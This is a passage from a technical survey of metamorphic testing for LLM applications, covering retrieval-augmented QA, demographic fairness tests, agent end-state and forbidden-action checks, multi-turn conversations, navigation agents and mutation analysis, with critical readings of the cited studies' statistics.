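The highest fault rates come from the relation that is easiest to dispute. Kim and colleagues added a false statement without removing the true one, and expected the system to adopt the new statement or point out the conflict. For example, they counted it as a fault when a system kept answering that a yoga studio had launched virtual reality meditation classes after they added a statement contradicting this. But ignoring one of two conflicting statements may be reasonable if nothing shows which is newer. Elsewhere, they counted adopting a false statement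 as the fault. Replacing the fact in every passage gives a clearer test, because then the passages support only the new answer.

Another of their examples may be a false alarm. They asked for "a significant obstacle" that a runner named Emily had faced in training. After they shifted the passage boundaries, the answer changed from an ankle sprain to the difficulty of combining running with a full-time job. If the document describes both as obstacles, both answers are correct, just as "son" and "successor" were both correct for Charles II.

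To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of RepLiQA answers and agreed with it on 93% to 95% of them. Only four of those pairs were violations, so the check gives little information about how many reported violations are real. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judge treated two answers as equivalent when people considered them different, such as "late 2023" and "September 12, 2023". The people weren't confident about these cases.

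Kim and colleagues also compared how well their method and RAGAS detect wrong answers. RAGAS is a set of metrics that score a single answer and the passages retrieved for it. The metamorphic relations had an F1 of 0.927 on RepLiQA and 1.000 on the financial questions, while the best RAGAS metric reached 0.570.

The perfect scores follow from the design, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The financial answers are numbers, and the source answers are already known to be correct, so comparing a new answer with the source answer is the same as comparing it with the label. RepLiQA, where the answers are free text, is more informative, but its source answers are also known to be correct. In an application without labels, some source answers would be wrong, and the relations would miss any errors repeated in the follow-up answers. The RAGAS faithfulness score has a different limitation, since an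 answer can score well by following an irrelevant passage.

### Repairing the answers

Relations can also help correct an answer before the user sees it. *ChatGPT Inaccuracy Mitigation during Technical Report Understanding* (2024) presents CHIME, which helps developers ask questions about technical reports. ChatGPT first checks its own answer by working through follow-up questions. CHIME then rewords the original question in three ways and compares the answers. For instance, "What causes error X in module Y?" becomes "Why does error X occur in module Y?" The user normally sees only the final answer.

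Comparing a model's answers to reworded versions of a question can't correct an error that appears in every answer. An application that already makes this comparison will also tend to pass paraphrase tests, so the tester should check it with other metamorphic relations.

Kim and colleagues tried to repair the system instead of individual answers. Increasing the number of retrieved passages from one to five fixed 32.5% of the faults that appeared when they changed the documents, and having a language model rerank the evidence fixed 30.8%. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.4 fixed 32.6% of the faults that appeared when they changed the retrieved passages, and reranking fixed 23.2%. At least one of the repairs worked for 43.1% of all faults, but for only 10.2% of those on RepLiQA.

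Some of these faults might have disappeared without any repair. In the LLMORPH study, which used older models and other tasks, about 39% of violations did not recur when Cho and colleagues reran the same inputs. Kim and colleagues counted a fault as repaired if any of several attempts succeeded, so random variation alone had several chances to produce an apparent repair. Rerunning the unrepaired system the same number of times would show how much of the 43.1% came from the repairs.

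## Substituting names and demographic attributes

If an employer uses a language model to score job applications, a résumé should get the same score whether the name at the top is Emily or Greg. To test this, the tester changes only the name and compares the two scores. The two versions form a matched pair, which is a metamorphic group under an invariance relation. Economists have long tested human employers in a similar way, by sending out fictitious applications under different names and counting the replies.

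The same test works if we change "he" to "she" in a loan request, or change the patient's religion in a medical note. A program can make these edits from a list of terms, but it has to change every trace of the attribute. If Emily's résumé still says she captained the men's rugby team, the system may react to the contradiction instead of the name.

### What a name stands for

A name suggests age, class, religion and region as well as gender and ethnicity. Most Americans would guess, for example, that a woman named Mildred is several decades older than one named Madison. If a system scores a résumé lower when only the name is changed from Emily to Lakisha, the tester knows that the name affected the score, but not whether race, class or some other association was responsible.

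It helps to use several names for each group, match them for the age and class they suggest, and look at the results for each name. With only one name per group, the test shows only how the system treats those particular names, however many résumés are tested. Stating the attribute outright removes most of the ambiguity about what a name signals, but it is less realistic, since few people mention their religion when they apply for a loan.

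Testers often call the edited résumé a "counterfactual". *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as fair if its output stays the same for every pair of inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute. This definition compares texts, whereas a causal counterfactual describes what would have happened if the applicant herself had been a man. He might have gone to a different school, held other jobs and taken a shorter career break, so much of the résumé would be different. Changing the name leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged, so the test can only show whether the system reacts to the name.

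### Random differences and a consistent gap

Suppose a tester runs 100 pairs of résumés through two systems that score each résumé from 1 to 10. The résumés in a pair are identical except that one has a man's name and the other has a woman's. Whenever the scores in a pair differ, they differ by one point.

| System | Man's copy scores higher | Woman's copy scores higher | Same score | Violation rate | Mean gap |
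|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 pairs | 30 pairs | 40 pairs | 60% | 0 |
| Second | 45 pairs | 15 pairs | 40 pairs | 60% | 0.3 |

Both systems are equally inconsistent, but only the second favours men on average. The violation rate can't show this because it ignores the direction of each difference. The signed mean gap keeps the direction:

mean gap = (1/n) Σ (score with the man's name − score with the woman's name)

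A permutation test shows whether chance could easily produce a mean gap of 0.3. For each matched pair, the tester tosses a coin and swaps the two scores if it lands heads, because if the name has no effect, the scores could just as well have come out the other way round. The tester then recalculates the mean gap and repeats the process several thousand times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the gap is at least as far from zero as the original.

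For the second system, the exact p-value is about 0.0001, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean gap is roughly 0.16 to 0.44. If each résumé appears with several pairs of names, the tester should average the differences for each résumé before computing these statistics, so that each résumé counts only once.

A system can be unfair even if its mean gap is zero. For example, it might add a point for men who apply for engineering jobs and for women who apply for nursing jobs, so the tester should also calculate the gap for each type of job. The tester can also run the unchanged résumé repeatedly to see how much of the 60% violation rate comes from the system's ordinary inconsistency.

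The effect of a gap depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. If almost everyone scores 7 or 8 and the employer interviews everyone above 5, a gap of 0.3 changes few decisions. If the employer interviews only those who score 8 or more, the same gap could change many. It therefore makes sense to compare decisions as well as scores.

### High violation rates in free text

Most fairness studies of language models compare free-text outputs. A difference between two such outputs doesn't obviously favor either group, so the studies only count differences. Their results then depend largely on the method used to decide whether two outputs differ.

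Parziale and colleagues built CAFFE, a tool that starts from 1,508 pairs of sentences expressing stereotypes. From each pair, it takes a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group, such as emotional sensitivity, gay men and straight men. GPT-4o mini then writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the group. The researchers ran a sample of 10,858 prompt pairs on three models and counted a fairness bug whenever the similarity of the two answers fell below 0.9. The table compares two of the similarity measures they tried on the same pairs.

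| Model | Latent semantic analysis (based on which words occur together) | BERT embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | at most 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | under 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | under 10% |

Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it found the most bugs, but they had no labels showing which differences were real bugs. By their standard, a comparator that rejected every pair would have done even better. They also don't appear to have run the same prompt twice, so ordinary variation between answers to the same prompt could account for many of the failures.

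The same problem affects their comparison with METAL, the framework by Hyun and colleagues. On Llama 2, CAFFE's violation rate was 94% for toxicity detection and 99% for sentiment analysis, compared with about 32% and 68% for METAL. Parziale and colleagues conclude that CAFFE detects more unfair behaviour, but a stricter comparator would also raise the rates. One of their example prompts is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and its counterpart is about straight men. Good answers to the two could well differ. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that not every difference is unfair, and leave the final judgement to the tester.

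Reddy, Srinivasan and Kanewala (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used classifiers to compare the sentiment and tone of answers from GPT-4 and Llama 3. They filled 12 templates with attributes such as religion, occupation and marital status to make 4,700 source inputs, and applied 17 relations that add, remove, replace or rearrange those attributes. On Llama 3, most relations produced between 1,500 and 2,500 violations for tone, but fewer than 500 for sentiment. Reddy and colleagues conclude that tone is the more sensitive measure of unfairness.

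The relation with the most tone violations on Llama 3 only reorders the details about the person, such as changing "a 30-year-old African American software engineer" to "an African American software engineer, 30 years old". The person's race, age and job stay the same, so these violations aren't evidence that the model treats one group worse than another. They more likely come from random variation in the answers or errors by the tone classifier, and the same noise probably inflates the counts for the relations that do change an attribute.

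The study was meant to find intersectional bias, which affects a combination of attributes, such as being both Black and a woman. Reddy and colleagues report which combinations produced the most violations, including religion with political views and marital status. This doesn't show which people got worse answers, or whether the combination mattered beyond its separate parts. For résumés, a tester could check this with four versions and calculate the difference between two gaps:

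(Black man − Black woman) − (white man − white woman)

If race and gender have separate effects that simply add up, the result is zero on average.

*GenFair* (2025), another tool for generating fairness tests, reports fault detection rates of 0.73 for GPT-4 and 0.69 for Llama 3 with eight relations. Its example of a counterfactual relation is flawed because the edit changes the attribute but also changes "is recognized" to "is not recognized". An answer about someone who is not recognized should have a different tone, whoever the person is. The paper also gives the temperature as 0.7 in one place and 0 in another, so it is unclear how much random variation to expect.

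The number of attribute combinations grows quickly, so *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (Giramata, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) ranks fairness relations by the diversity of their sentences to decide which to run first.

### What people found in Meta-Fair's violations

In *Meta-Fair*, Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues (2025) first tried METAL's rule, which requires identical answers, but it flagged every pair. They then used a language model to compare the answers and had people check a sample of its verdicts.

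Meta-Fair has 14 relations covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. GPT-4o mini generated 3,350 tests, and 11 models answered them. Llama 3.3 70B judged the results and flagged 29% of the 36,850 runs as biased. The rate ranged from 21% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 47% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

Two reviewers checked 670 of the flagged tests. The table shows five of the relations. The last column is calculated from the published precision and the number of invalid tests.

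| Type of question | Share of runs flagged | Confirmed as biased |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence | 85% | 48 of 50 |
| Open question with one attribute added | 42% | 43 of 50 |
| Multiple choice | 35% | 41 of 50 |
| Same question about people with different names | 14% | 13 of 20 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 3% | 35 of 50 |

Romero-Arjona and colleagues report an average precision of 92%, but this figure appears to leave out 86 tests in which the prompt or the answer was invalid. If those count as false alarms, as they would for a team reading the reports, the share of real violations in the sample falls to about 80%. Weighting each relation by its number of flagged runs gives about 84%.

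In some of the invalid tests, models took the names "Krishna" and "Moses" to mean the religious figures, although the question was about ordinary people. Other prompts changed the question. For example, adding "from a Taoist perspective" to a request for personal development tips asks for different tips, so giving different tips is not an error.

Even the confirmed violations vary in seriousness, because the reviewers counted stereotypes, shifts in tone and significant changes in content. One clear fault came from QwQ 32B, which had to rate from 1 to 5 whether someone could be a reliable friend. It gave a polygender person 1 and a genderqueer person 5. When o3-mini had to choose the leadership style generally expected from a woman and from a man, it chose "nurturing and collaborative" for the woman and "authoritarian and directive" for the man. This answer may accurately describe what people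 expect, so it is weaker evidence that the model shares the stereotype.

The models reacted less to names than to stated attributes. When asked which skills a Hindu software developer needs, some models added cultural awareness to the technical skills. They may have treated "Hindu" as part of what the user wanted to know. The weaker reaction to names could therefore reflect less bias, or it could be that a name is less likely to be mistaken for part of the question. Romero-Arjona and colleagues describe judging such cases as subjective for both people and models.

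They also tested whether judges do better when they see both answers instead of only the one with the attribute. Seeing both raised the average share of biased cases that the judges found from 40% to 83%, but lowered their precision from 74% to 58%. The average F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.65, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.61 while flagging nearly every pair, so the improvement is weaker evidence for comparing pairs than it first seems.

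### Demographic terms and retrieval

A demographic term can also change which passages a retrieval-augmented system finds. In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) added each of 21 terms for race, gender, sexual orientation or age to 100 texts for sentiment analysis. For each text, the system retrieved four online comments from a collection of about 140,000, and a small language model then classified the text's sentiment.

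| Part tested | What changed | Violations in 2,100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever alone | Number of toxic comments among the four retrieved | 28.5% |
| Whole system with Mistral 7B | Sentiment label | 18.0% |
| Whole system with Llama 3.2 3B | Sentiment label | 30.2% |
| Whole system with Nemotron 8B | Sentiment label | 33.0% |

These minor edits therefore caused as many as a third of the relations to fail. However, the study has no control that adds irrelevant, non-demographic words, such as "a tall person". If those words changed the label equally often, the system would be fragile in general rather than sensitive to demographic groups.

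Racial terms caused about half of the violations in every model, and Oliveira and colleagues recommend testing them first. But they don't say how many of the 21 terms were racial. If ten were, racial terms would account for 48% of violations even if every term caused the same number. A violation rate for each term would show whether racial terms cause more violations than the others.

Oliveira and colleagues also argue that the retriever is the main source of the bias, because race, sexual orientation, gender and age rank in the same order for the retriever and the whole system. But unequal numbers of terms across these categories could produce that order in both. As with the recipe page, it would be better to test the language model separately by adding the term to the text but keeping the original four comments.

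To measure the retriever's stability, they add the average distance between the two sets of retrieved comments to the share of comments whose toxicity label changed. They call the robustness "low" if the sum exceeds 1.31. This cut-off is the 75th percentile of their own data, so about a quarter of their queries had to be rated "low", however good the retriever was.

### Hiring studies and developers' audits

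Tests of decisions give clearer results than tests of free text, because a decision either favours or disfavours the person. Researchers at Anthropic tested their own model, Claude 2, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They wrote 70 scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's age, gender and race. Without instructions not to discriminate, the model tended to favour women and non-white people over white men, and to disfavour older people. A test only for bias against women and minorities would have missed the first pattern. Adding the instructions reduced the gaps.

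OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) varied the user's name instead of the name of the person being assessed. A language model compared the answers and found that fewer than 1% of the differences between names reflected a harmful stereotype. This rate is far lower than CAFFE's, partly because OpenAI counted only harmful stereotypes, while CAFFE counted any large difference in wording.

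The direction of the gap can depend on the combination of attributes. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower ones. A test of gender alone would have found the advantage for women but not the particular disadvantage for Black men.

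Adding realistic detail to a prompt can also create gaps that a simple prompt doesn't show. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions against bias worked well in simple hiring prompts. When they added a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. One possible reason the 10% limit matters is that a small preference changes more decisions when many candidates are close to the cut-off.

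These studies tested models that have since been replaced, and their results may not hold for newer ones. Testers should use the employer's full prompt, since a model that passes with a bare résumé may still fail in the actual application. They should also use the full prompt when they retest a model after developers have changed the prompt or fine-tuned the model on its violations. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) covers finding and reducing such violations.

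### When the attribute should matter

The main objection to matched pairs is that some attributes are relevant to the decision. A doctor should consider an ectopic pregnancy when a young woman has lower abdominal pain, but not when a man does. A model that listed the same possible causes for both patients would make a medical error, yet it would satisfy the invariance relation. Meta-Fair's reviewers found a similar case when a prompt asked for a ranking of religious texts from a Christian and then a Jewish perspective.

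The tester can decide in advance which outputs the attribute may affect. For a patient with abdominal pain, the list of possible causes may change with the patient's sex, but the urgency of treating severe pain probably shouldn't. For a broken wrist, even the diagnosis should stay the same. In some cases a directional relation is better, such as one requiring pregnancy to appear among the possible causes when the tester changes the patient to a young woman. Someone who knows the field has to write these rules, so they take longer to prepare than a list of names.

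Another objection is that names are imperfect proxies, since a gap between the results for Emily and Lakisha may reflect class instead of race. This limits what the tester can conclude about the cause, but the gap is a fault whatever its cause if the name is irrelevant to the job. The objection is more serious when the test finds no gap, because the model may not have associated the chosen names with the intended groups. Repeating the test with the attribute stated outright can help rule this out.

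### Equal pairs and unequal groups

A system can also treat every matched pair equally and still produce different outcomes for two groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the system accepts everyone except those who have had a career break. Ten of the men and 30 of the women have had one, so the system accepts 90% of the men and 70% of the women. Changing the name on a résumé never changes the decision, so both the violation rate and the mean gap are zero.

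Whether this is unfair depends partly on whether a career break predicts job performance, which changing names can't show. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers how similar individuals are treated, not outcomes across groups. To find a gap like this one, the employer has to compare groups' acceptance rates among real applicants, then check whether the criteria behind the difference are justified.

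## Agents: equivalent tasks, tools and end states

An agent that can book, buy or refund changes things outside the conversation, so the tester has to check what it did as well as what it wrote. Suppose a manager asks an agent to book a meeting. In one run, the agent checks the calendar, books the slot and replies "Done". In another, it lists the week's meetings, books the same slot and replies with a summary. The replies and the tool calls differ, but both runs are correct. Two runs can also end with the same reply, "Your meeting is booked", even though the agent booked the meeting in only one of them.

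In *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that checking for equal output is often unreliable in LLM applications, because the context, stored replies or a new version can change the output for the same input. They recommend checking for consistent behaviour instead. For an agent, the end state is usually the most useful thing to compare.

### From equal text to equal end states

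Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, defines a task by a written request d, a starting state S₀ such as an empty calendar, the tools the agent may call, and a verifier v. The verifier is a program that returns 1 if the end state meets the goal and 0 if it doesn't. An action metamorphic relation pairs a transformation φ, which rewrites the request, with an expected relation ψ between the two end states. In most cases ψ requires only that the verifier give the same verdict:

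v(S, S₀) = v(S′, S₀)

Here S is the end state after the request d, and S′ is the end state after φ(d). Both runs start from S₀.

The transformations include substituting synonyms, paraphrasing, reordering conditions, adding irrelevant details and changing date formats. Another adds a correction, so "Book Tuesday, sorry, Wednesday" should have the same effect as "Book Wednesday". The tester can also replace a date with "tomorrow", but only if the agent's clock shows the day before that date.

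Requiring two runs to get the same verdict is a weak test, because two failing runs also meet it. Two passing runs can still leave different end states. In one of Gupta's sample tasks, the agent must book Bob on the cheapest flight from London to Paris, with fares of 300 and 500. The verifier checks that Bob has a confirmed reservation on the cheaper flight, so an agent that booked him on both flights would also pass.

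Comparing the database rows directly would expose the extra booking, unless both runs made it. It also avoids having to write a verifier for every task. But it is too strict when several end states are correct. If the runs book different flights that both cost 300, the tester should compare the fares and not the flight numbers.

### What ReliabilityBench measured

ReliabilityBench reports success rates instead of violation rates, so its verifiers serve as test oracles. It presents the results as a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task. Here ε measures how heavily the tester has rewritten the request, and λ measures how often the tools fail. Requiring success in every run is demanding, because an agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs will succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time.

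Gupta tested full agents, whose tools changed simulated data for a calendar, a travel service, a support desk and an online shop. The agents used Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o, both now old. They followed either the ReAct design, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, or Reflexion, which also has the model review its failures. Each agent ran 20 tasks twice at each of three levels of rewriting, with and without tool faults, for 480 runs per model across the two designs.

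With the original requests, Gemini succeeded in 96.88% of runs, and with the heaviest rewriting in 88.12%. GPT-4o fell from 95.00% to 88.75%, at 82 times the cost. Gemini's figures match 155 and 141 successes in 160 runs, pooled over both fault levels. (One caption instead presents the 96.88% as the share of cases without faults in which both runs succeeded.)

The 160 runs cover only 20 tasks with eight runs each, so two tasks that failed every time could account for the whole drop. The heaviest rewriting also combined several transformations, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the failures.

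Some of Gupta's other conclusions depend on differences of two or three runs. He finds ReAct more robust than Reflexion, but with Gemini under the heaviest rewriting, ReAct succeeded in 72 of 80 runs (90.0%) and Reflexion in 69 (86.3%). He also finds, from another 320 runs comparing kinds of fault, that rate limits, where a service refuses requests that come too quickly, reduced success the most. The agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits and in 77 of 80 with a mixture of faults. He also claims that single runs overstate reliability by 20–40%, but the largest gap in his results by domain is 12.5 percentage points.

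Agents coped best with timeouts, succeeding in 79 of 80 runs, which Gupta attributes to their ability to retry. But retrying is safe in the benchmark because it returns the timeout error without running the tool. A real booking service may complete a booking and then lose the connection before confirming it, so a retry would book twice. It makes sense to simulate timeouts both before and after the tool runs, and to require the same end state as in a run without faults. If a fault is permanent, the agent should instead report the problem and leave no half-finished booking.

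### One booking in two date formats

One of ReliabilityBench's calendar tasks is to book a meeting called "Review" at 09:00 on a given date. To test date formats, the source request could give the date as "3 April 2027" and the follow-up as "2027-04-03". The tester should avoid "03/04/2027", which means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States, because an agent could reasonably book either day.

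1. Restore the calendar, the email outbox and the agent's memory from a saved copy, and set the clock to a fixed date.
2. Run the agent on the source request. Save the calendar rows, the outbox and the log of tool calls.
3. Restore everything again. Otherwise, the slot will already be taken, and a careful agent will rightly decline to book it.
4. Run the agent on the follow-up request and save the same records.
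5. Compare the title, date and time in the calendar rows. Ignore row numbers and creation times, which can differ between any two runs.
6. Compare the outboxes and the logs.

The table shows a made-up result.

| Record | "3 April 2027" | "2027-04-03" |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar at the end | Review, 3 April, 09:00 | Review, 3 April, 09:00 |
| Tool calls | Check, book | Check, book, cancel, check, book |
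| Emails to colleagues | One invitation | Two invitations and one cancellation |

In the follow-up run, the agent misread the date as 4 March, booked that day, noticed the mistake and corrected it. The final calendars matched, but the agent made more than twice as many tool calls and sent colleagues two unnecessary emails. If the task had involved a non-refundable ticket, the correction would also have cost money.

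Emails and payments are hard to undo, so the tester should require them to match exactly between the two runs. A single pair of runs can't show that the date format raised the number of tool calls. The tester needs repeated runs for that, and should report a verdict such as AgentAssay's "inconclusive" when there are too few.

The comparator can also hide a fault if it reformats the data before comparing it. ReliabilityBench's calendar files meetings under the text of the date, such as "2026-01-01". If an agent saves a meeting under "3 April 2027", a search for "2027-04-03" won't find it. A comparator that converts both dates to one format would still report that the rows match. Searching for the meeting with the calendar's own tool would reveal the fault.

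A directional relation, which specifies how the result should change when the request changes, catches some errors that occur in both runs. If the requested date changes from 3 April to 4 April, the booking should move by one day, so an agent that books nothing in either run fails the test.

### Changing the tools

A language model chooses a tool from a list of names and descriptions. Bhardwaj counts this list as part of an agent's source code, along with the prompt and the choice of model. A test that edits the list therefore changes the system under test and is partly a differential test. It is still worth running because suppliers rename tools and rewrite their descriptions.

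| Change | What must stay the same | When the relation fails to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a tool | The tool's function and the values passed to it | The new name suggests another function, such as "buy_flight" for a tool that only holds a seat |
| Reorder the list | The tool and the values | The prompt says to prefer tools near the top |
| Paraphrase a description | The tool and the values | The paraphrase loses a condition, such as that the hold is temporary |
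| Write a date or quantity another way | The value after conversion | The new form is ambiguous or less precise |

After a renaming, the comparator has to translate the new name back to the old one, just as it translates letters back to contents when multiple-choice options are shuffled. For quantities, it should convert the units before comparing. If a shop's ordering tool expects grams, "1.5 kg of tea" and "1,500 g of tea" should both produce the value 1,500, since a value of 1.5 would order only 1.5 g.

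ReliabilityBench varies the date format in requests but leaves the tool names, descriptions and order alone, so its results don't show how often editing the tool list changes an agent's choice of tool. A tester can measure this by comparing how often the choice differs between the original and edited lists with how often it differs between two runs with the original list.

A different choice of tool isn't always a fault, since an agent can check a date with either of two calendar tools and make the same booking. The choice matters more when the tools have different effects. For instance, Gupta observed support agents closing tickets that they should have passed to more senior staff. It is therefore useful to report changes in the end state separately from changes in tool choice.

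### Forbidden actions

Rewording a request should not make an agent take an action that its rules forbid. Suppose a shop's assistant may not refund more than £100 without a manager's approval. If it refuses "Refund my £240 coffee machine", it should also refuse "I'd like my £240 back for the coffee machine". This relation needs no verifier because it compares the two decisions, but it misses the error if the agent grants both refunds. Since the shop has a written rule, the tester can use it as a test oracle and check each run separately.

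The rewording must not change whether the request is permitted. "My manager approved the £240 refund" adds a claim that the agent may need to check, so it belongs in another test. Asking for three refunds of £80 is also a different request, but it would have the same effect as the forbidden £240 refund. If the rule covers the total, the agent should refuse the three refunds too.

For this test, the comparator has to search the tool log for both attempted and completed actions, because the end state may not show them. An agent might issue the refund and then reverse it, or try to issue it and fail because the payment system blocks the call. Reading another customer's records may leave no trace in the database. One way to check that the comparator catches such actions is to delete the refund limit from the agent's prompt.

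Rare failures take many runs to detect. If an agent issues a forbidden refund in one run out of 200, a test with 20 runs will miss the problem about 90% of the time. The test set should also include requests for refunds that the rules allow, reworded in the same ways, to catch an agent that refuses everything.

### Reasoning problems without tools

Some studies that refer to agents test only a model's reasoning. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 19 problems in science, mathematics and economics. The models wrote out solutions but had no tools and no environment to change.

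The study applied eight relations. One left the problem unchanged, and four paraphrased it, reordered its facts, lengthened it or shortened it. Two placed it in an academic or a business setting. The last added a contrast with another scenario or a common misconception.

The researchers used embeddings to measure how similar each solution was to a reference solution. They called a response stable if the edit changed this similarity by less than 0.05. Stability ranged from 27.0% to 79.6%, but it doesn't show how often the final answer changed. Two wrong solutions can be equally similar to the reference, and a correct solution can become less similar because the model explains it differently. They also ran each input only once at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the instability is probably random.

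de Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models within a family tend to be less robust. Their stability rates show this in only one of the three families in which they tested two sizes:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Hermes 4 | 50.7% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss | 27.0% | 64.5% |

By another measure, the average size of the change in similarity, the smaller Hermes model was more robust than the larger one, but the larger gpt-oss model was still more robust than its smaller version.

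Adding a contrast was the only edit that lowered average similarity for every model, by 0.088 to 0.449. The researchers acknowledge that this edit doesn't strictly preserve the meaning. A solution that discusses the added scenario will be less similar to a reference that doesn't mention it, so the drop may not reflect worse reasoning.

### Conversations and browser extensions

In a conversation, the meaning of a question can depend on what came before it. *MORTAR* (Guo, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 500 conversations about short stories, containing 7,983 questions. It shuffled, removed or repeated questions, alone or in combination, which gave seven kinds of edit and 3,500 new conversations.

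Suppose the question "How old is he?" originally follows a question about Alex. After shuffling, it may follow one about Bob, so the correct answer may change. MORTAR has to work out which relation applies to each question:

1. A language model rewrites the question so that it makes sense on its own, once for the original conversation and once for the edited one. This might give "How old is Alex?" and "How old is Bob?"
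2. The model answers both rewritten questions.
3. MORTAR calculates the embedding similarity of the two questions and of the two answers. If the average is at least 0.8, it treats the meaning as unchanged.

The system's answer must match the one in the dataset if the meaning is unchanged and differ from it if the meaning has changed. Two further relations compare the system's own answers. Answers given where the meaning is unchanged must agree with each other and differ from those given where it has changed.

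Requiring a different answer is risky, because Alex and Bob may be the same age. The sorting step also makes mistakes. When Guo and colleagues checked it on 141 questions, it recognised 76% of those whose meaning had changed. A language model asked to decide directly recognised only 4%, because it called almost every pair equivalent.

Each of the eight systems tested was a language model with a prompt and a story but no tools. The average violation rate was 30.01%, ranging from 19.75% for Gemma 2 9B to 52.64% for the smallest Qwen2 model. GPT-5's rate was 20.65%. About 14% of the violations came from conversations in which the system had originally answered every question correctly, so the edits can expose problems that the unedited dataset doesn't.

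The relations that use the dataset's answers produced about 77% of the violations. A team without labelled conversations could use only the other two relations, so it should expect far fewer violations from the same tests.

Two researchers checked 120 of MORTAR's violations by hand and confirmed 75.8%, compared with 60.8% for METAL's edits. They counted a violation as false only if both agreed, so unresolved disagreements raised the confirmed share. They also accepted some violations because the answer was far too long, which is a fault when the prompt asks for brevity but a less serious one than a wrong fact.

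When Guo and colleagues raised GPT-5-nano's reasoning effort from low to high, its violation rate fell slightly, from 28.78% to 25.11%, but it wrote about eight times as many tokens.

*ASSURE* (Gao, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) applies metamorphic testing to browser extensions that use AI. The system under test is a finished application, and its input includes the page open in the browser. For example, if a user asks an extension to summarise an article, changing an advert beside the article should not change the summary.

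### Plans that succeed inefficiently

An agent can reach the right end state by a wasteful route. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, looked for such routes in simulated robots searching a house for objects. Their tool, NoD-DGMT, tests full agents that see the rooms and move through them, but these agents are navigation systems, not chat models with software tools.

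In one case, an agent took 367 steps to find a toilet. When the researchers added an intermediate goal, it took only 113. A detour can't make the shortest route shorter, so the original route was inefficient. This resembles the shortest-path check from 1998:

cost(A to B) + cost(B to C) ≥ cost(A to C)

NoD-DGMT has four relations of this kind. In each, the edited task should not take fewer steps than the original:

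- **Detour:** The agent looks for a different object for a quarter of the original number of steps, then returns to its goal.
- **Changed action:** The tester replaces the action halfway through the plan, and the agent continues from there.
- **Stricter condition:** The agent's camera has a narrower field of view.
- **Changed scene:** The furniture has different materials, or the lighting changes.

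The tool generates several possible edits and selects the one that differs most from the original, such as the detour farthest from the original path. It discards a pair if either run fails to reach the goal, because the step counts can't then be compared.

Wu and colleagues tested four navigation models, with 200 source tasks for each relation. The average violation rate was 31.9%. Across models, the rate ranged from 23.7% to 50.3% for detours and from about 16% to 24% for changed actions. Selecting the most different edits raised the average rate by 4.3 percentage points.

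A violation is unusually strong evidence because the shorter route normally works for the original task too, so the tester has found a better plan as well as an inconsistency. The violation rate is harder to interpret, since saving even one step counts as a violation. If path lengths vary randomly between runs, the edited task could take fewer steps in up to half of the pairs even if the edit had no effect.

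A stronger objection to calling these plans faulty is that even a sensible search can start in the wrong room when the agent doesn't know where the toilet is. One violation that Wu and colleagues examined came from a detour that showed the agent more of the house early on. In another, dimmer light made a bed stand out from the background, and the path fell from 149 steps to 44. The lighting case suggests a weakness in the agent's vision, but the detour may only show that the original search was unlucky, which even a good planner can't always avoid.

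## Judging a set of relations by the faults it detects

A violation rate measures how often one system violates one relation. It doesn't measure the adequacy of a set of relations, meaning which faults the set would reveal. For example, a team may need to know whether ten relations from Cho and colleagues' catalogue of 191 would detect a prompt edit that broke the shop's refund rules. Finding effective relations also takes manual effort, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a long-standing obstacle to wider use of metamorphic testing, and a relation that reveals no new faults wastes that effort.

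Mutation analysis measures adequacy by experiment. The tester copies the system, puts one deliberate fault into each copy and runs the relations on all the copies. Each faulty copy is a mutant. A relation detects a mutant (testers say it "kills" it) if the original system satisfies the relation and the mutant violates it. A comparator that rejects every pair of outputs therefore gets no credit, because the original would fail too. The result for the whole set is the mutation score:

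mutation score = mutants detected / (mutants made − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original despite the change, so no test can detect it.

### Four relations and five mutants

Suppose the shop's assistant decides whether a customer qualifies for a refund. It looks up which defects the shop's policy covers, and its prompt sets a limit of 60 days from purchase. The tester uses four relations. Paraphrasing the complaint, back-translating it or changing the customer's name should leave the decision the same. The fourth relation moves the purchase date from 10 days ago to 100 days ago, which should change the decision from "refund" to "no refund". The table shows made-up results for five mutants.

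| Mutant | Paraphrase | Back-translation | Later claim | Change of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
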